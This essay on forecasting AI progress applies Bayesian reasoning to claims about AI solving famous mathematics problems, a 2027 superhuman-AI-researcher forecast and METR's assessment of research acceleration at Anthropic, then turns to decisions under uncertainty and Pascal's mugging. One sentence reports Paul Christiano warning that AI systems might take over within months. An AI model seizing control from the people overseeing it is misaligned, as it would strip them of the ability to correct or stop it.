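These results don't settle whether AI can do the whole job, because human mathematicians still have to absorb the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had not explained its procedure. He thought the system might be a step towards AGI, or might only work in fields where a program can check the answers. "Pure fantasy" was a bad description of the forecast about results, but his doubt about other fields is still reasonable.

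The words "largely by itself" also mattered. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* reports that two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes for about a year alleged that OpenAI found out and raced to beat them. One suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). People who bet on the Millennium reading without first agreeing how much human help to allow could now be arguing over who won.

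### What a sound update would have been

Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by December 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". His forecast covered about 29 months, so the one-year estimates in the table need extending to the same period for comparison. If the chance is the same every month, 8% a year becomes about 19%. The sceptical estimate of 0.9% becomes 2%, and the generous 30% becomes 57%.

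By this reckoning 7% was low but reasonable. It is close to the 6% that the researchers' median implies over the same period, which suggests that the Olympiad result had barely changed his estimate. The outcome favours a forecast of 19% over one of 7% by only 2.7 to 1.

The timing also involved luck. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars running its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Without the rivalry, the same model might have solved Navier–Stokes months later, or OpenAI might not have tried. Nobody could have predicted this in July 2025, so it shouldn't affect how much credit a forecaster who said 19% deserves.

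A listener who reasoned well would have raised their estimate from about 10% to about a third for the research result, and from 2% to about 8% for a Millennium problem. Calling either forecast "pure fantasy", if that means a chance below 1%, was defensible only for the Millennium problem, and only under the most sceptical assumptions.

Jumping to 90% on Schmidt's word would also have been a mistake, even though he was right. Going from 10% to 90% requires the odds to grow 81-fold. The Olympiad accounts for a factor of 3, so Schmidt's word would have to account for the remaining factor of 27. A listener who trusted him that much should also have believed his April 2025 forecast that AI would replace most programmers within a year, which turned out to be wrong.

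His success should raise his credibility a little. But Todd chose him after the results were known, and others made similar forecasts that failed. For example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. In the podcast interview, which Smith (2025) reported on in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, Schmidt also said it was "pretty much in the bag" that there would be AI experts in every field within five years. That forecast covers medicine, law and history as well as mathematics, and his argument about scale-free practice doesn't apply to most of these fields.

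### The forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues all think that a superhuman AI researcher, one good enough to replace a company's human researchers, will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development much. No company is likely to replace all its researchers just to check this, so the forecast needs a substitute test. An outside evaluator could give AI agents and a team of leading researchers the same budget and research questions, then ask judges to compare the results without knowing who produced them. The forecast would count as correct if the judges preferred the agents' work by 31 December 2027. The test is imperfect because good research can take longer than any evaluator would wait.

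The group's forecast assumes no slowdown. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Suppose a person gives the forecast 40% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown in time to matter is 20% likely. Their overall estimate is 34%, but the number to compare with the group's is 40%, because both assume no slowdown.

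A listener can base the prior on forecasts from August 2026. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028, which is after the forecast's deadline, and companies tend to miss such targets. Amodei's forecast about code took two and a half times as long to come true as he allowed. The author's prior for the end of 2027 is 15%.

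The group might have made this forecast even if it were false, because its members want an industry-wide pause and a near date helps them argue for one. But they had published later dates less than three months earlier, and had pushed their dates back in 2025, so they don't just predict every year that it will happen in the next one. They also explained what changed their minds. Their biggest single source was a METR study of Anthropic, so how much the forecast should change one's estimates depends mostly on that study.

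### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz quotes their account of what they saw: test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing budgets, staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. They worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration.

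The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. An earlier Anthropic document gave a figure of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

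METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It credits AI with perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but this is a judgement and much less certain than the 1.9. The two numbers together give AI's own contribution. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the group's figure. Other values that METR considers possible give quite different answers:

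| Overall pace | If AI caused 50% of the gain | If AI caused 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The top row is roughly what Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. If the truth lies there, the study is no surprise and hardly any reason to change a forecast. The bottom row would put events far ahead of *AI 2027*. (The 50% column is the author's addition.)

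METR also gives reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in general, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But AI could soon take over more research tasks and speed up progress again. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

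The most dramatic number is the weakest evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Such answers also depend on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in the value of the work. METR's own employees, who know that people have overestimated AI's help before, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

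Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative from the full version, which ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had also refused a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

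A reader therefore has to judge METR instead of the argument. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had been playing down the speed-up, even though it was about to sell shares and might have liked investors to hear that its progress had doubled. In August it told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July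 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, a finding like METR's had perhaps a 60% chance of appearing by now, compared with perhaps 20% if not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The group's own modelling adds a little more evidence, and the author would give it a ratio of 1.2.

| Author's estimates | Prior | Ratio for METR's study | Ratio for the group's modelling | Result |
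|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 5% | 1.5 | 1 | 7% |
| Central | 15% | 3 | 1.2 | 39% |
| Generous | 30% | 4 | 1.5 | 72% |

The weakest step in the reasoning resembles the one in Schmidt's case. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but a superhuman researcher also has to choose which experiments are worth running. AI closed a similar gap in mathematics sooner than most people expected, but a program can check a proof in minutes. An experiment on a large model can cost millions of dollars and still leave researchers unsure what it showed. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. OpenAI's records of real work show little gain in reliability, which is another reason for caution.

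The group wrote "likely" without giving a percentage or a spread. But its members also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Such an AI would also be a superhuman researcher, so each member's probability for a superhuman researcher must be at least as high.

### Many readers of one report

After the study came out, many people besides the AI Futures Project announced earlier dates. Paul Christiano gave three days of talks on the situation. In Mowshowitz's summary, he warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised his views.

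Counting each of these people as further evidence can inflate an estimate. Suppose a listener has reached 35% after reading METR's study, then hears that five well-informed people have moved to 2027, and gives each of them a ratio of 2. The five ratios multiply to 32, which raises the estimate to about 94%.

But people who trust METR would have revised their forecasts after reading the study whether or not a superhuman researcher is coming. If each had a 90% chance of doing so if one is coming and an 85% chance if not, each revision has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. The five together then raise the estimate from 35% to about 41%. Even that increase is too large, because people who revise their views in the same week also read each other. If Anthropic's index turned out to be misleading, all of them would be wrong for the same reason.

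The agreement among the group's own methods has a similar weakness, because nearly all of the recent data behind them come from one company. Besides its full model, the group used several simple methods, and most of them pointed to 2027 or 2028. One extends METR's estimate of the pace, another extends staff members' reports of their own productivity, and a third extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is done by AI.

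A few sources do add information. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and may know how fast work there is progressing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, well before METR's study, but attributed it to models that reason at length, not to AI doing research. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, partly because one impressive Anthropic model might have resulted from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's finding about compute removes much of that doubt.

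Mowshowitz, whose own estimate for 2027 is a little under 50%, barely moved after METR's study. He complains that others should have moved months earlier, since they could have expected to be persuaded later. Suppose that in August a person would have gone to 45% if METR found a doubling and to 15% if it did not. If they thought a doubling was 70% likely, because Anthropic had more or less said so, they should already have been at 36%. If they distrusted a company that was preparing to sell shares, and thought a doubling only 40% likely, they should have been at 27%. Jumping from 27% to 45% is a reasonable response to an outside check, but jumping from 10% is not, unless they had thought METR would almost certainly contradict Anthropic. Mowshowitz is probably right about many of the people who moved furthest, but an evaluator's confirmation justified a larger change than he allows.

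### Checkpoints for 2027

The first checkpoint should be Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised it within weeks. Since the analysis will draw on the same data, agreement with METR should change one's estimates little, but a large disagreement would matter.

A second measurement of the pace in mid-2027 would be more useful. If a superhuman researcher is going to arrive by December, progress at Anthropic should probably have sped up further by June. Suppose the chance of a pace of 3 or more is 60% if the researcher is going to arrive by then and 20% if not. A listener who starts at 39% would rise to 66% if the pace reached 3 and fall to 24% if it didn't. The same study at OpenAI or Google would be better still, because the estimate would no longer depend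 on one company's index.

Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures, Todd expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. If people are still setting most of the research direction in July 2027, the December forecast will look too early.

### Acting on a claim that is probably false

A person who gives the 2027 forecast 7% still has to decide whether to do anything about it. A precaution pays for itself, on average, if

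probability of the event × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

People often argue about a probability without checking whether any decision depends on it. Suppose a government office can spend $1 million on a plan for a sudden jump in AI ability, and the plan would save $50 million if the jump came by the end of 2027. The plan is worth buying at any probability above 2%, so the sceptic at 7% and the enthusiast at 72% should both pay for it. Their disagreement matters for a measure that costs $20 million and would also save $50 million, because it breaks even at 40% and only the enthusiast should pay for it.

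It also helps if a precaution is easy to undo. A hospital that believed Geoffrey Hinton in 2016 could have taught its trainee radiologists to work with AI, which would have done little harm if he was wrong. Closing the training programme would have left it short of radiologists for years. Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

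Bets are an easy way to find out what people believe. In 2022 Gary Marcus challenged Elon Musk to bet on Musk's forecast of AGI. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts raised the total to $500,000, but Musk did not reply (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). His silence is weak evidence of what he believes, because the sum was small relative to his wealth. A bet that both sides accept is more informative. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour, that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for a top journal at a cost of at most $100,000 each. If Besiroglu wins three times what he stands to lose, the bet makes sense for him if he thinks the probability is above 25%, and for Litt if he thinks it is below 25%.

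In a bet on a disaster, the sceptic can pay first, since a pessimist who won an ordinary bet couldn't collect. If the sceptic hands over $100 now and gets $150 back in January 2028 unless the disaster has happened, the deal favours the pessimist only if the chance of disaster is above one third (ignoring interest). Someone who says 50% and refuses those terms may not believe the number, or may just have better uses for their time.

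A well-known weakness of multiplying probabilities by stakes is that a large enough stake can justify anything. Somebody could claim that a $1,000 donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion future lives. That averages out to 1,000 lives, or one dollar per life, and no hospital can save lives that cheaply. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

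One reply is that nobody measured the one-in-a-trillion chance. The true chance could be a million times smaller, and the donation might be just as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, in which case the two possibilities cancel. The speaker can also add zeros to the promise at will, so a bigger promise is no evidence of a bigger reward. Still, ignoring every small probability would be too crude. Engineers rightly design nuclear reactors against accidents they expect less than once in ten thousand years, but they can base that figure on failure records for pumps and valves.

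Even the sceptical estimate for the 2027 forecast is 7%, which is too high for the forecast to be a case of Pascal's mugging. But a request for money or obedience based on the forecast can still be one. The chance that AI will replace the best researchers may be 39%, while the chance that a particular donation changes what happens next could be far too small to estimate. A donor can test such a request by replacing the future of humanity in the calculation with an ordinary loss, such as the cost of a bad financial crisis. If the donation is worthwhile only with the larger stake, the donor needs direct evidence that it would make a difference.
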